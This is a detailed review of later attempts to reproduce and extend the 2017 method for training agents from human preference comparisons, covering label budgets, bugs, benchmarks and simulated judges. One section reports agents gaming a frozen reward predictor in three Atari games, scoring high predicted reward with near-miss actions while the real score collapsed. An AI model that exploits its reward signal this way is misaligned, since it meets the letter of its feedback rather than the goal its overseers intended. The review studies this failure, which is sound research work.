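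Part of the gap between 7 seconds per question and the 3 to 5 seconds reported in 2017 may come from the software. The labeler typed a letter into a terminal window, and the program spent half a second between questions collecting new clips. Labeling was still the main bottleneck, since a run that reused saved answers took only half an hour.

Rahtz doubted that the Enduro result showed much about generalization. By the end, the labels covered nearly every position the car could take on the track, so the predictor might have memorized which positions people liked. A small number of labels is enough only if the predictor generalizes beyond the clips people judged, and a task with so few distinct situations is a weak test of that.

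For Pong, Rahtz suggests training the agent for 20 million timesteps on synthetic labels, twice as many as for training on the game's score. He doesn't report how many labels the agent received, so his success doesn't show whether 3,300 are enough. He noticed that the learned reward seemed to rise slightly whenever the agent hit the ball, although the game gives no points for that. This fits Christiano and colleagues' suggestion that a learned reward can be better shaped than the true one.

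Rahtz repeated only one of the 15 scored tasks, Pong, and he didn't use human labels for it. In Enduro, his agent learned to keep level with other cars rather than pass them. He didn't attempt the robot tasks, the backflip or the other five Atari games.

### The parts he left out

Rahtz's version leaves out several parts of the 2017 method. It trains one reward predictor instead of three. It picks pairs of clips at random because his early experiments suggested that this was more likely to succeed. It uses only dropout to limit memorization, omitting the penalty on large network weights. It requests comparisons at a constant rate instead of a falling one.

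The other missing part is the assumed 10% chance that a judge answers at random. Rahtz couldn't see how to add it in a way that affected the gradients, the quantities that determine how training adjusts the network. It does affect them if the adjustment goes inside the logarithm of the loss. Write $P$ for the probability that the plain softmax formula gives to the clip the judge actually chose. The strength with which that answer pushes the two clips' predicted totals apart is

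$$1 - P \ \text{ without the assumption, and } \ \frac{0.9\,P(1-P)}{0.9\,P + 0.05} \ \text{ with it.}$$

If the judge picks a clip whose predicted total is 1 lower than the other's, $P$ is about 0.27, and the assumption reduces the push from 0.73 to 0.61. If the chosen clip's total is 10 lower, $P$ is about 0.00005, and the push falls from almost 1 to about 0.0008. An answer that contradicts a very confident prediction therefore has almost no effect. This protects the predictor from a labeler's mistakes, but it also makes the predictor's own confident errors harder to correct. The dot and Pong tasks couldn't show whether the assumption helps, because their labels came from a program that makes no such mistakes.

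Rahtz's results show that an agent can learn these three easy tasks without any of the missing parts, but those parts may still help on a harder game such as Qbert, or when labels are scarce. Protection against memorizing, for example, matters most when there are few labels, and Rahtz may have supplied plenty of synthetic ones. He did keep the opening batch of comparisons before the policy starts learning and the further comparisons while it learns, both of which the 2017 researchers considered important.

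### Bugs that the predictor's accuracy didn't reveal

After Rahtz finished the basic implementation, his training runs kept failing, and it took him a couple of months to find out why. The policy and the reward predictor both receive the agent's observations, but he had forgotten to normalize them (put them on a standard scale) for the predictor. He had also made a mistake in normalizing the predicted rewards. The predictor's accuracy on comparisons looked fine throughout.

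In the dot task, training improved a great deal when Rahtz gave the network the difference between successive frames instead of the frames themselves. He couldn't explain why such a simple task needed this, but it was a clue that the pixels weren't normalized. Subtracting one frame from the next sets the unchanging background to zero, which hides the effect of not normalizing the pixels.

Rahtz found a second problem during a final cleanup of the code. The predictor processes the two clips in a pair with two copies of the same network, and dropout was switching off different parts of each copy. When he made it switch off the same parts in both, training stopped working completely, although prediction accuracy looked exactly the same.

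Rahtz doesn't explain why the correction did so much damage. Independent dropout may have helped by adding noise to the difference between the two predicted totals, which discourages overconfident predictions. Using the same dropout for both copies cancels some of that noise. Whatever the cause, the predictor's accuracy didn't reliably show whether the agent would learn. A predictor can rank clips correctly without giving the agent the useful rewards it needs at individual steps, including in situations that no labeled clip shows.

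Rahtz ran the dot task three more times with settings that had worked before, but only one run succeeded. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. If it were one in three, and a person labeled each attempt from scratch, a budget of 700 comparisons per run would mean about 2,100 comparisons per success.

Rahtz expected the project to take three months, but it took eight. Getting the dot task to work took four times as long as writing the first version of the code. By comparison, labeling for the Enduro run took at most two hours. He spent about $850 on rented computers, $650 of it on Google's cloud service and the rest on FloydHub, and also used his university's computers. Christiano and colleagues had estimated $25 for the computing in a single Atari run, about 1/34 of what Rahtz spent. He blamed part of the bill on his own inefficiency and a large part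 on having to repeat runs with different seeds.

### OpenAI's code and later versions

In 2017, OpenAI released its own code as *rl-teacher*, which gave other researchers an easier place to start. It isn't an independent test of the method, because two of the original researchers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, designed the system. OpenAI described it in the announcement as an interface with three learning algorithms and reported no benchmark scores.

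The main worked example in OpenAI's code trains a variant of the Hopper on 1,400 synthetic labels and compares its learning curve with that of ordinary training. This was the largest robot budget in the 2017 experiments and twice the 700 comparisons that people provided, so repeating the example wouldn't test that well-known figure. A second example uses human labels to train Reacher, the robot arm. It collects 175 comparisons before learning starts, as in 2017, and then requests another every few seconds, with no fixed total. The instructions suggest teaching the arm to spin counterclockwise, which is not the scored task. The code also comes with selected videos of a Walker posing as a ballerina and a Cheetah tap-dancing, but no count of the comparisons used to train them.

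Max Harms, who wrote much of *rl-teacher*, also built an Atari version designed to get more information from each human answer. It sorts clips by preference using a red-black tree, a structure that keeps a sorted list quick to search. To place a new clip, a person compares it with a clip near the middle of the list, then with one near the middle of the remaining half, and so on. If the tree stays balanced, sorting 100 clips takes roughly 600 comparisons, and the finished order ranks all 4,950 possible pairs. The method depends on consistent answers, because one mistake early in a search puts a clip in the wrong half of the list, and every ranking derived from that position may then be wrong.

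In spring 2020, Cody Wild did most of the work of reorganizing Rahtz's code for researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The new version works with any environment that supplies images and with a wider range of learning algorithms, and it can start from an agent that already has some training. It omits everything Rahtz omitted, so anyone who uses it as a baseline is testing Rahtz's simplified method, not the full 2017 one. Wild reported no new results. The last change to the code was in July 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

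AE Studio, a software consultancy, built a simpler implementation for teaching. Unlike the 2017 system, it pauses training until the user has labeled the latest batch of clips, so one person can run the whole process. It learned to balance a pole on a cart after two rounds of labeling and training, which took less than 30 minutes total.

AE Studio's agents did much worse on Atari. In Donkey Kong, the agent moved right toward the first ladder but got stuck before reaching it. In Pong, it kept its paddle near the bottom of the screen, where it returned the ball, but it lost every point played to the top half. The developers thought more training would fix both problems but didn't try it, because they wrote the code to teach the method rather than to set records. They don't report how many comparisons either agent received, so it's unclear whether the agents needed more comparisons or more training.

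### Tests on small tasks

Two projects by researchers at Berkeley include the algorithm in larger collections. One is *imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022), a software library with seven algorithms that learn from demonstrations or preferences. Automated tests cover 98% of its code, which helps catch programming errors but doesn't measure how well agents learn. The 2022 paper reports performance for only four of the algorithms, on five robots with five runs each, and the preference method isn't one of them. The library's later *Benchmark Summary* reports ten runs instead of five, for the same four algorithms.

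The library picks clip pairs at random by default, as Rahtz did, but it lowers the label rate during training, as the 2017 experiments did. According to its guide to preference comparisons, synthetic labels are the only built-in option, but users can connect their own source of labels. Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, has published a tutorial that combines the library with judgments from its workers.

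The library's own tutorial on preference comparisons again shows that a predictor's accuracy can reveal little about how well the agent will perform. The tutorial trains a predictor on 200 synthetic comparisons from Pendulum, a task in which scores are negative and closer to zero is better. The predictor ends up ranking 95.5% of its training comparisons correctly, but an agent trained on the learned reward scores an average of −1,348, no better than the roughly −1,200 that the agent averaged at the start. The main reason is probably that the final agent trains for only 1,000 steps to keep the tutorial short, while the instructions recommend 100,000 for a skilled agent.

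Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) ran the more informative tests in *DERAIL*, using ten tiny tasks, each built to test one ability of the algorithm. They labeled clips with the true reward, gave each run 500,000 timesteps and repeated everything with 15 random seeds. They used mostly default settings and did no tuning, so a careful user might get better results. Average scores were reasonable, but results varied widely between seeds, with some runs matching an expert and others doing little better than acting at random. Labeling errors can't explain this spread, because a program supplied all the labels.

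Exploration was one of the method's weak points. In the Branching task, the agent has to make ten correct two-way choices in a row, and any wrong choice leads to a dead end with no reward. Random behavior succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average. If a judge compared 700 pairs of random attempts, only one or two pairs would likely include a success, and nearly all the rest would be ties. Adding more of these comparisons would help only slowly. Demonstrations work better here because they show the correct path directly.

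Freire and colleagues suspect that the problem extends to less extreme tasks, because the agent's behavior determines which clips the judge sees. If the agent happens to reach a very good situation that no labeled clip has shown, the predictor gives it an essentially arbitrary reward, probably lower than the reward for a fairly good situation the predictor has already learned about. Training then teaches the policy to avoid the new situation, so the judge gets no further clips of it and can't correct the mistake. Something similar could explain why AE Studio's Pong agent stayed at the bottom of the screen, although nobody tested this.

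They tried three remedies. The most dependable was having the agent choose a random action 10% of the time while producing clips for comparison. On every task, scores were about the same as with the original version or substantially higher. Slowing down the policy's learning helped a little on Branching. A bonus for unfamiliar behavior helped more there, but it made agents do badly on two tasks with many possible situations, perhaps because they explored too much. These remedies change which clips the judge sees without adding any comparisons, so the number of comparisons needed depends partly on how the agent explores.

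The tests also confirmed the danger of letting attempts end early. In one pair of tasks, the agent can end the attempt at any time, and every step earns the same reward, +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Any two clips of equal length then earn the same total, so every comparison is a tie and the predictor learns nothing. Whether the agent stays or quits depends on the predictor's random starting values, so some runs of a task scored like an expert and others like a random agent.

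The preference method had an advantage in other tasks. It was the only method that succeeded when the agent started from a different position than the expert who had provided demonstrations, because its judge compares the agent's own behavior. On a task of sorting short lists, a version whose predictor looked only at the situation, not the action, got the highest score among the methods that learn from people.

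### What the repeats add up to

None of these projects repeated all 15 scored tasks with human labels. Their results overlap with the original tasks only on Pong and a variant of Hopper, and none reports a human-labeled run at the 2017 budgets of 700 or 5,500 comparisons. The original laboratories ran a broader repeat in 2018, when Ibarz and colleagues trained a different kind of agent on nine Atari games.

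| Who | Task | Labels | Comparisons | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (*rl-teacher*) | Hopper variant | Synthetic | 1,400 | Not stated | Learning curve, no score stated |
| OpenAI (*rl-teacher*) | Backflip and other tricks | Human | Not stated | Not stated | Selected videos |
| Rahtz | Dot to the middle of a square | Synthetic | Not stated | 3 reruns of settings that had worked | 1 of 3 succeeded |
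| Rahtz | Pong | Synthetic | Not stated | Not stated | Learned |
| Rahtz | Enduro, level with other cars | Human | 500, then more during training | Not stated | Learned, shown on video |
| AE Studio | Balancing a pole on a cart | Human | Not stated | Not stated | Learned in under 30 minutes |
| AE Studio | Pong and Donkey Kong | Human | Not stated | Not stated | Partly learned, then got stuck |
| Freire and colleagues | Ten small diagnostic tasks | Synthetic | Not stated | 15 per task | From expert level to near random |
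| imitation tutorial | Pendulum, shortened training | Synthetic | 200 | 1 | No improvement |

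## What did the same laboratories find when they repeated the Atari experiments in 2018?

In 2018, six researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI, three of them from the 2017 team, returned to Atari. Ibarz and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether demonstrations by an expert player could make up for the weaknesses of comparisons, so their study isn't a strict repeat. The closest thing to an official repeat is one of their conditions, which used comparisons alone on six of the seven 2017 games. With slightly more human feedback than in 2017, the agents in that condition played Breakout and Enduro much better than before, and BeamRider and Qbert much worse.

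### Nine games and four budgets

Ibarz and colleagues left out Space Invaders because they had no demonstrations for it. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are hard to explore by trial and error. Agents learned from demonstrations alone, comparisons alone, both, or both plus some automatically generated comparisons. Each condition had three runs of 50 million agent steps. A program answered most of the comparisons.

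| Budget | Comparisons | Collected before training | Labeling time at 750 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 6,800 | 500 | 9.1 hours |
| Half | 3,400 | 250 | 4.5 hours |
| Quarter | 1,700 | 125 | 2.3 hours |
| Sixth | 1,133 | 83 | 1.5 hours |

Ibarz and colleagues estimated that people make 750 comparisons an hour, or one every 4.8 seconds, which is near the slow end of the range reported in 2017. Their full budget is 24% larger than the 5,500 comparisons used in 2017.

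The biggest change was replacing the 2017 agent, A2C, with a version of DQN. A2C learned from what it had just done, while DQN stores its last million steps and learns from them repeatedly. Each time DQN reuses a step, the current reward predictor scores it again, so new labels also improve the rewards for earlier steps.

The researchers also changed the predictor. They trained one network instead of three and kept every comparison instead of only the latest 3,000. After every 100,000 agent steps, they trained the predictor on 6,250 batches of 16 pairs, or one pair per step, which was ten times the typical rate in 2017. To stop the network from memorizing so few examples, they added noise to the screens and a penalty on large predicted rewards.

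In 2018 the laboratories used a single predictor, so they could no longer choose pairs of clips by how much several predictors disagreed. They chose pairs at random instead, which had worked just as well when they tried both methods. They give no scores for that comparison, so it is unclear how many games it covered.

### Scores that don't match 2017

The table shows the average scores from comparisons alone, with synthetic labels in 2018 and almost certainly in 2017 too.

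| Game | 2018, 3,400 labels | 2018, 6,800 labels | 2017, 3,300 labels | 2017, 5,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 40 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,400 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Qbert | 7,800 | 5,800 | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 |

Ibarz and colleagues call their results "significantly different" from those of 2017 and give one reason, the switch from A3C (the family of algorithms that includes A2C) to DQN. They don't report a statistical test, so they probably mean that the difference is large.

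The explanation is convincing for Enduro. The 2017 agent did poorly there even when trained on the true score, so its score of 0 is weak evidence about the labels. With a different agent, 3,400 labels were enough for a score of 1,400, more than twice the expert tester's average.

The type of DQN agent used in 2018 seems to have trouble with BeamRider whatever the source of its reward. Ibarz and colleagues list a score of 5,170 for one that had both demonstrations and the true reward, about half of what the 2017 agent achieved from labels.

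The Qbert result is harder to explain. The same DQN agent could play well, scoring 21,800 with demonstrations and the true reward. Yet from 6,800 comparisons alone, it scored less than half as much as the 2017 agent did from 5,500. With about 3,300 comparisons, however, it did better than the 2017 agent.

Any of the changes to the predictor could have contributed too. Running the old agent with the new predictor would have isolated the agent's effect, but the researchers don't report doing so. The two sets of scores do show that a label budget applies to a particular combination of game and agent, so the number of comparisons needed for Enduro depends on which algorithm learns from them.

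### When more comparisons didn't help

Doubling the budget from 3,400 to 6,800 raised scores on three of the six games, left Pong's unchanged, and lowered those on BeamRider and Qbert. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because each condition had only three runs. Across all four budgets, the BeamRider score without demonstrations peaked at a small budget and then fell.

Pong took very little synthetic feedback in any condition. The smallest budget was 1,133, so 5,500 was probably several times more than Pong required.

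Breakout and Seaquest showed no clear trend. A Breakout agent's score depends heavily on whether it learns to tunnel through the wall of blocks and bounce the ball behind it, and scores varied widely between runs. In Seaquest, the agents never learned to surface for air, which limited their scores however much feedback they received.

Seaquest also shows a limit of learning from comparisons. The game gives far more points for collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface than for shooting an enemy, but a comparison records only which clip is better, not by how much. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. The predictor can learn the difference only from a chain of comparisons, such as one pair in which 11 beats 10 and another in which 100 beats 11, and random pairs provide such a chain only by luck.

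Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and additional comparisons brought no benefit in Hero. The judge sees only clips of the agent's own play, so if the agent makes no progress, the clips look much alike and the agent learns little from the judge's choices.

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, a large share of the pairs had no points in either clip, so the program marked them as ties. More comparisons of this kind help little, as in the Branching task.

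In principle, a person could do better than the program here by rewarding promising exploration. Ibarz and colleagues found that their labelers preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This led to what they call "reward pits", in which the agent got trapped repeating the same fruitless behavior.

### What demonstrations saved

An expert game tester provided the demonstrations by playing three to nine episodes of each game. At 15 steps per second, this amounts to between 12 minutes of play for Breakout and 84 minutes for Qbert. The agent first learned to imitate the tester and then improved through comparisons.

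On Qbert, demonstrations plus about 1,100 comparisons, the smallest budget, beat the full 6,800 comparisons alone. The combination took 2.9 hours of human time (1.5 labeling and 1.4 playing), about a third of the 9.1 hours spent labeling 6,800 comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues say that across their experiments demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, improved scores significantly, and half did about as well as the full set.

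This saving depends on expert play, and an hour of that is harder to get than an hour of a contractor's labeling. It is also unavailable for a task like the backflip, which nobody can demonstrate with a joystick. Demonstrations from a mediocre player can also lower the agents' scores, as they did on Enduro, where the tester averaged only 641 and the agents beat that in every condition.

The automatic comparisons took no human time. The program paired each of the 1,000 clips in the opening batch with a random clip of the tester's play and recorded the tester's clip as the better one, which added 1,000 comparisons to the full budget. These comparisons helped on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye but hurt on Breakout, where the tester didn't tunnel behind the wall.

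The table compares agents that had all this help with the DQN agents that had demonstrations and the true reward.

| Game | Demonstrations and comparisons (full budget, plus automatic ones) | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
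| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

On two games, the agent trained on comparisons did better than the agent that saw its reward at every step. It did worse on seven, and fell furthest behind on Seaquest. Ibarz and colleagues argue that this test is unfair because the comparisons covered at most 340,000 agent steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience. They say that an agent shown the true reward on only 1% of its steps would do very poorly, but they don't report results for one.

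### Labels from contractors

Contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning also labeled comparisons, at the full and half budgets. Because all of these runs included demonstrations, the 2018 study didn't test human labels under the 2017 conditions and can't confirm or overturn any of the 2017 results from human feedback.

If each budget had one run on each of the nine games, contractors answered up to 91,800 comparisons in the 2018 experiments. That is about 122 hours of work and twice as many comparisons as in all the human runs on scored tasks in 2017. Ibarz and colleagues write in the caption of their main results figure that each experiment had three runs, but elsewhere they state that only one run with human labels was available. The results with human labels therefore have the same weakness as the earlier ones, which also came from single runs.

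Training with human labels also took longer. Contractors labeled a batch of clips about every six hours, during which the agent took about 1.2 million steps. At that pace, a full run takes ten days, compared with about one day in 2017. Under the label schedule, the first batch would contain about 565 comparisons, or 45 minutes of work, and the last about 60, or 5 minutes.

On most games, the agents did about as well with human labels as with synthetic ones. Human labels worked better only on BeamRider, probably because people gave credit for progress that the score ignores. They worked clearly worse on three games. In Pong and Breakout, the labelers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, people penalized dying, which the score does not penalize, and the agent became passive.

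For Breakout, the instructions may be partly to blame. The 2017 instructions began by telling labelers that the agent should "hit the ball with the paddle". Ibarz and colleagues followed the earlier practice of asking people to judge only what they could see in the clip, but they don't reprint their wording. When labelers consistently reward the wrong thing, more labels only make the predictor learn the wrong goal more accurately. Too few labels can still be part of the problem, since Pong improved significantly when the number of human labels doubled, even though the synthetic runs had needed very few.

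The study also helps explain the result in Qbert, where the 2017 run with human feedback never got past the first level. In 25-step clips, the human labels did not distinguish covering one tile from covering two, while the synthetic labels did. Over 1,000-step stretches, the predictor trained on human labels still matched the score well. The 25-step result supports the 2017 researchers' suspicion that short Qbert clips are hard to judge, but an agent that started from demonstrations could apparently cope.

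### Mistakes

The 2017 researchers had assumed a 5% error rate without measuring it. Ibarz and colleagues report mistake rates of 5% to 10% in their human runs but don't explain how they identified mistakes. If they counted every disagreement with the game's score, some of those mistakes would be deliberate judgments, such as the dislike of dying in Montezuma's Revenge.

To test the effect of such errors, they used the program as the judge, with the full budget and demonstrations, and made it answer wrongly at various rates. At the error rates seen in people, performance fell only slightly on most games. It fell seriously in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that a few wrong answers can outweigh the few informative ones. Ordinary carelessness therefore explains little of the gap between people and programs on games like Pong and Breakout, and differences in what people valued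 explain more.

### A few hundred bits an hour

Ibarz and colleagues turned to demonstrations partly because they estimated that comparisons convey only a few hundred bits an hour per person. The 2017 figures from Christiano and colleagues imply about 1,000 labels an hour, but a label can carry less than one bit of information.

Ibarz and colleagues don't derive their figure, but their other numbers give about the same result. By the earlier formula for labeling mistakes, an answer carries 0.71 bits at a 5% error rate and 0.53 at 10%. That makes 400 to 540 bits an hour at 750 labels an hour, or 530 to 710 at the 2017 rate of 1,000. Ties and questions with predictable answers reduce the yield further. The full budget of 6,800 comparisons carries 3,600 to 4,900 bits, which would fit in about 600 bytes.

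Playing the game conveys far more information. A demonstrator chooses one of 18 joystick actions 15 times a second, which could amount to 225,000 bits an hour if every action were equally likely at each step. The real figure is much lower because players often hold the stick in one position for many steps, but it is still high enough that a single episode could matter.

The predictor also doesn't use all the information in the labels. In Enduro, points accumulate continuously with speed, so two nearly identical clips may differ by one point, and the program picks a winner where a person would see a tie. The predictor never learned to reproduce these choices, and its loss was more than four times the lowest possible value. The agent still played well because the predictor had learned the events that matter, such as crashes.

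The researchers tried several ways to get more out of each label. Starting the predictor with layers from a network already trained to recognize images slightly improved results on a few games. Training it on unlabeled screens as well didn't help much, and asking for comparisons between two clips of the tester's play made no difference.

The 2017 paper said that cutting the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. But in late 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind, put the amount of feedback first on its list of open challenges and called it a crucial question whether people could label enough data within a realistic budget. Although the paper was concerned with tasks harder than Atari, the method had already failed on Montezuma's Revenge, one of the harder Atari games, with every number of labels the laboratories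 tried.

### What the labels leave behind

Each run produces a trained agent and a reward predictor. If the predictor has learned the goal, it should be able to train a new agent with no further human input, so the original labels could serve more than one agent. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing the predictor from their most successful run on each game and training a new agent on it from scratch.

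The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while the labels were still coming in. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The predicted reward climbed during training while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the predictor. DeepMind (2020) calls this specification gaming and has collected dozens of cases, including these three, in the list *Specification Gaming Examples*. In each of the three games, the predictor rewarded the agent for actions it never had to finish. In Hero, the agent fired shots that narrowly missed a spider. In Montezuma's Revenge, it made moves that looked like the start of grabbing a key, and in Private Eye, moves that looked like the start of catching a suspect.

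Such a loophole tends to close while people are still comparing pairs of clips. Some pairs include the near misses, a judge prefers the other clip, and the reward predictor adjusts. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the feedback had stopped.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) examined the problem more closely in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using synthetic labels on the HalfCheetah robot. They varied how long the original agent trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Longer training produced a better original agent, but new agents trained on its frozen predictor did worse. With long training, most of the clips showed a robot that already ran well, so the predictor had been trained on few comparisons that would help an untrained agent. In a separate test in a small two-room world, averaging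 five predictors prevented these failures. With a single predictor, nearly as many new agents did substantially worse than the original as did better. This was a toy problem, but it suggests that dropping the 2017 ensemble may have hurt Ibarz and colleagues' system in a way their main scores didn't show.

The 2017 Atari predictors would probably have done badly in the same test, despite being used in an ensemble. By the end of a run, their training data no longer included any judgments of the untrained agent's behavior, which a new agent would need first.

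## Do later benchmarks and studies with human labelers support the 2017 numbers?

Later studies only partly support the 2017 numbers. In 2021, researchers at UC Berkeley rebuilt the method and tested it on three other simulated robots. Their agents did worse than agents trained on the true reward, even with at least twice the original 700 comparisons. A 2020 study got better results on five of the original robots, but its "human" labels probably came from a program. Newer algorithms have learned a few behaviors from as few as 50 comparisons, while some robot-arm tasks allowed up to 50,000.

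### Running the 2017 method again

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) compared a new algorithm with the 2017 method, which they rebuilt around PPO, the successor to TRPO, and called Preference PPO. Preference PPO kept the three reward predictors and chose pairs by how much the predictors disagreed. The tasks used a different set of simulated robots, from the DeepMind Control Suite. A cheetah had to run, and a two-legged and a four-legged robot had to walk. A program answered the comparisons, and each condition had ten runs.

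Preference PPO received 1,400 or 2,100 comparisons. Lee and colleagues report that it was "unable to match PPO" trained on the true reward, but they don't make clear which budget this refers to.

This contradicts the 2017 result less than it seems to. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their agents could "nearly match" ordinary training with 700 synthetic labels, and a small shortfall would fit both descriptions. Neither paper's text gives the scores. The robots, their rewards and the learning algorithm also differed. Clip length probably matters less here, since the clips had 50 steps and those in the 2017 robot tasks had 15 to 60.

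The timing of the comparisons also differed. The 2017 robot experiments collected a quarter of their comparisons before any learning. Preference PPO received its comparisons in equal batches of 45 or 70, so the first batch was about 3% of the total.

Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used tasks closer to the original ones. They trained agents on Walker, Hopper, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant for 30 million steps with 700 and 1,400 labels, again using PPO. They also tested "scaled" labels, which can take any value between 0 and 1 instead of only marking a winner or a tie. The table gives their approximate final scores with 1,400 labels.

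| Robot | True reward | Ordinary comparisons | Scaled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | not stated | about 500 above true reward | about 1,500 above true reward |
| Swimmer | 150 | 300 | 350 |
| Cheetah | 3,000 to 3,500 | 3,000 to 3,500 | 4,000 |
| Hopper | similar for all three | similar for all three | similar for all three |

They give no final scores for Ant. Runs with 1,400 labels generally scored higher than runs with 700. This appears to agree with the 2017 finding that 1,400 synthetic labels could slightly beat the true reward.

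Cao and colleagues refer throughout to human input, but their method section describes a "synthetic oracle" that always prefers the clip with the higher reward. Their estimate of labeling time also assumes one second per answer, which is too short for a person to watch a clip of the length used in 2017. The study probably used synthetic labels, so it can't show that 700 human labels are enough.

The true-reward baseline may also be weak. Its Swimmer score of 150 is near the bottom of the 141 to 287 interval that Henderson and colleagues found for TRPO, so training on the true reward may have gone badly. For Cheetah, the paper gives a reward formula that can't exceed 1 per step, so it couldn't produce a score of 4,000 in a standard attempt of 1,000 steps. It is unclear which reward the program used.

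The formula for the scaled labels uses only the winning clip's reward, although the paper describes the labels as recording how much better one clip is. Suppose clip rewards run from 0 to 100 after the program has dealt with outliers. A clip worth 90 that beats one worth 89 gets a label of 0.95, close to total preference, while a clip worth 10 that beats one worth 0 gets 0.55, close to a tie. The label therefore shows how good the winner was, which an ordinary comparison can't do. Because this is a different kind of feedback, only the column for ordinary comparisons is relevant to the 2017 budgets.

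### Getting more from each comparison

With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in all three walking and running tasks, though its method differs from the 2017 one.

First, the agent explores before anyone labels anything. For 10,000 steps, it earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations:

$$r = \log \lVert s - s^k \rVert$$

Here $s$ is the robot's current state and $s^k$ is the $k$-th most similar state it has visited. The farther apart they are, the less familiar the current state is and the larger the reward. By the time the first clips go to the judge, the robot has tried a variety of movements.

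Second, like the 2018 Atari agents, PEBBLE learns repeatedly from stored experience and rescores it with the latest reward predictor. In tests on the four-legged robot with 1,400 comparisons, this rescoring improved results significantly, and the exploration phase improved them further.

Lee and colleagues also added the exploration phase to Preference PPO, which then did better on both walking robots. So the 2017 experiments probably needed some of their 700 labels only because the robot started out moving at random.

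PEBBLE's agents also learned from much less experience. On Walker and Cheetah, the largest budget was 1,400 comparisons, supplied at a rate of 140 every 20,000 steps, so labeling ended within about 200,000 steps of training. Each comparison covered 100 steps. Although the comparisons were few, the judge saw clips totaling 14,000 of every 20,000 steps the agent took during labeling. That is 70% of the agent's experience in that period, or less if some clips overlapped.

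### A backflip from 50 comparisons

Lee, Smith and Abbeel did some of the labeling themselves, to teach behaviors that the benchmark didn't define or that agents learned badly from its reward. They watched one-second clips and spent at most an hour on each behavior.

| Behavior | Human comparisons |
|---|---|
| Hopper doing a backflip | 50 |
| Cart swinging a pole | 50 |
| Four-legged robot waving a front leg | 200 |
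| Walker using both legs | 200 |

The last behavior corrected a fault in the benchmark's own reward. A Walker trained on that reward earned the maximum score while walking on one leg.

The backflip took 50 comparisons, one-eighteenth of the 900 used in 2017. At the 2017 labeling speed of 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, 50 would take about three or four minutes.

However, the evidence for the figure of 50 is the same kind as for the 900. People who had designed the algorithm chose the better clips and published videos of the result, but they don't report how many times they tried or how often it worked. They did ten runs per condition only for the tasks that a program judged.

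The form of the predictor also affects what a robot can learn from a small number of comparisons. *Preference Transformer* reported that a robot learned a double backflip from 300 human comparisons, but not when the predictor judged each moment separately. That predictor's input doesn't show whether the robot is in its first rotation or its second, and more comparisons wouldn't add that information.

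### Judges that make mistakes

Almost all these benchmark results depend on labels from a program that never makes mistakes. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested programs that do. They ran PEBBLE and the rebuilt 2017 method, now called PrefPPO, on the two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks (pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole), with ten runs per condition. They gave PrefPPO the exploration phase too, so it was no longer quite the 2017 method.

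They scored each walking task as a fraction of what the same kind of agent earned when trained on the true reward, and each arm task by its success rate. They then changed one property of the judge at a time.

| Simulated judge | How it answers | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward | Fairly efficient learning |
| Skipping | Refuses to answer when neither clip earns much | Fairly efficient; better than perfect answers on the four-legged robot |
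| Tying | Calls a tie when the two rewards are close | Fairly efficient; better than perfect answers on the four-legged robot |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | Often poor |
| Random by degrees | Picks the better clip more reliably when the gap is larger | Often poor |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | Plotted, not discussed |

The paper's graphs show the size of these effects, but its text gives only their direction.

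The short-sighted judge gives each step 90% as much weight as the one after it, so the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the total weight. The first step carries less than 1% as much weight as the last.

Ties and refusals probably help because they keep meaningless answers out of the data. A perfect judge has to pick a winner even when two clips barely differ, and the predictor is then trained on a difference that doesn't matter. The judge that allowed ties declared one when the clips' rewards differed by less than a tenth of what the current agent typically earned over a clip. This evidence supports the 2017 instructions, which let people answer "tie" or "can't tell".

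The judge that errs more often when the clips' totals are closer follows the same softmax formula that the predictor assumes. If the totals differ by 1, it picks the better clip 73% of the time. By the formula used earlier for labeling mistakes, each such answer carries only about 0.16 bits, so the predictor needs many more answers and can learn slowly even when its model of the judge is correct.

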